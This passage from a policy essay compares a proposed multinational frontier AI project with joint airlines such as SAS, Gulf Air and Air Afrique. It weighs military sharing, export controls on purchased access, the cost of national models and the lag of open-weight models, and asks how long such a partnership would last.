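The military stakes are also much higher for a joint AI project. SAS could include neutral Sweden and two NATO members because it was a civilian business, and Intelsat's members kept their military satellites separate. Even so, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military systems. With AI, armed forces could use the same model as civilian customers, for example to analyse intelligence or attack computer networks. Forethought thinks this would be manageable if only the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand took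 part, since they already share intelligence. But that group would leave out the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies are essential to making chips.

### What an owner could do instead

The airline cases suggest that owners leave when they can manage without the joint venture. A state in an AI project could instead buy access from a leading American company, but such access has proved less secure than it looked. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both, according to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*. G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that nobody would pay for American models if they feared losing them at any moment.

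A guarantee of access would still cover only the models that companies offer, and the most capable models are often unreleased (Bello 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*).

A country that built a frontier model alone would be more independent, but that would probably be too expensive. Canada's $1.6 billion investment in Cohere is less than a third of what Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading cluster to cost in 2026, even if the investment is in US dollars. In *The Moonshot* (June 2026), Leicht argues that a country that wants real independence has to compete at the frontier. He concedes that even companies close to the frontier are struggling, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which was renting computing capacity to Anthropic.

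The cheapest alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at only three months for some capabilities but more than six months for open models generally. They also warned that security agencies might stop companies from publishing stronger models, which would widen the gap. A four-month delay matters little to a ministry translating documents but could matter a great deal to one defending a power grid against the newest attacks.

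### More durable or less?

There are reasons to think a joint AI project would last longer than a joint airline. Three of Gulf Air's owners left once they could afford their own carriers. Members of an AI project would probably find it harder to do the same, because the cost of reaching the AI frontier is rising much faster than any country's income. The benefits are also easier to share, since one model can serve people in Kuantan and London at the same time if the owners have enough chips to run it, while an aircraft can fly to only one of them at a time.

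The owners might not need to stay together for half a century, either. A permanent treaty would replace Forethought's draft treaty five years after AGI arrives, or in 2045 at the latest. 2045 is 19 years from now, and SAS, Air Afrique and Gulf Air all lasted longer than that as partnerships.

The case that a joint AI project would break up sooner is at least as strong. SAS once made a profit for seventeen years running, but an AI project at the frontier might need a much larger contribution from its owners every year. A state that left with a copy of the weights would also start with nearly the same capability as its former partners, whereas Oman and Qatar had to build up their airlines over many years. Taking the lead could be as dangerous for the project as falling behind, because the host or the largest owner might want to keep the results for itself, while the owners of a project that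 fell behind could turn to open-weight models.

Whether a joint AI project lasts depends largely on which countries own it. A project owned by mid-sized countries might hold together because they had no good replacement for it, just as Air Afrique's landlocked members had no good replacement for their airline. But lacking a replacement would not make every government pay.

A project led by the US would be more like the West African airline that Nigeria dominated, because one owner could carry on without the rest. Forethought thinks allies could still bargain with the US, which needs their chip technology and researchers. But Forethought adds that the US may stop depending on foreign chip companies if it develops its own industry, or once it has enough chips to build AGI.
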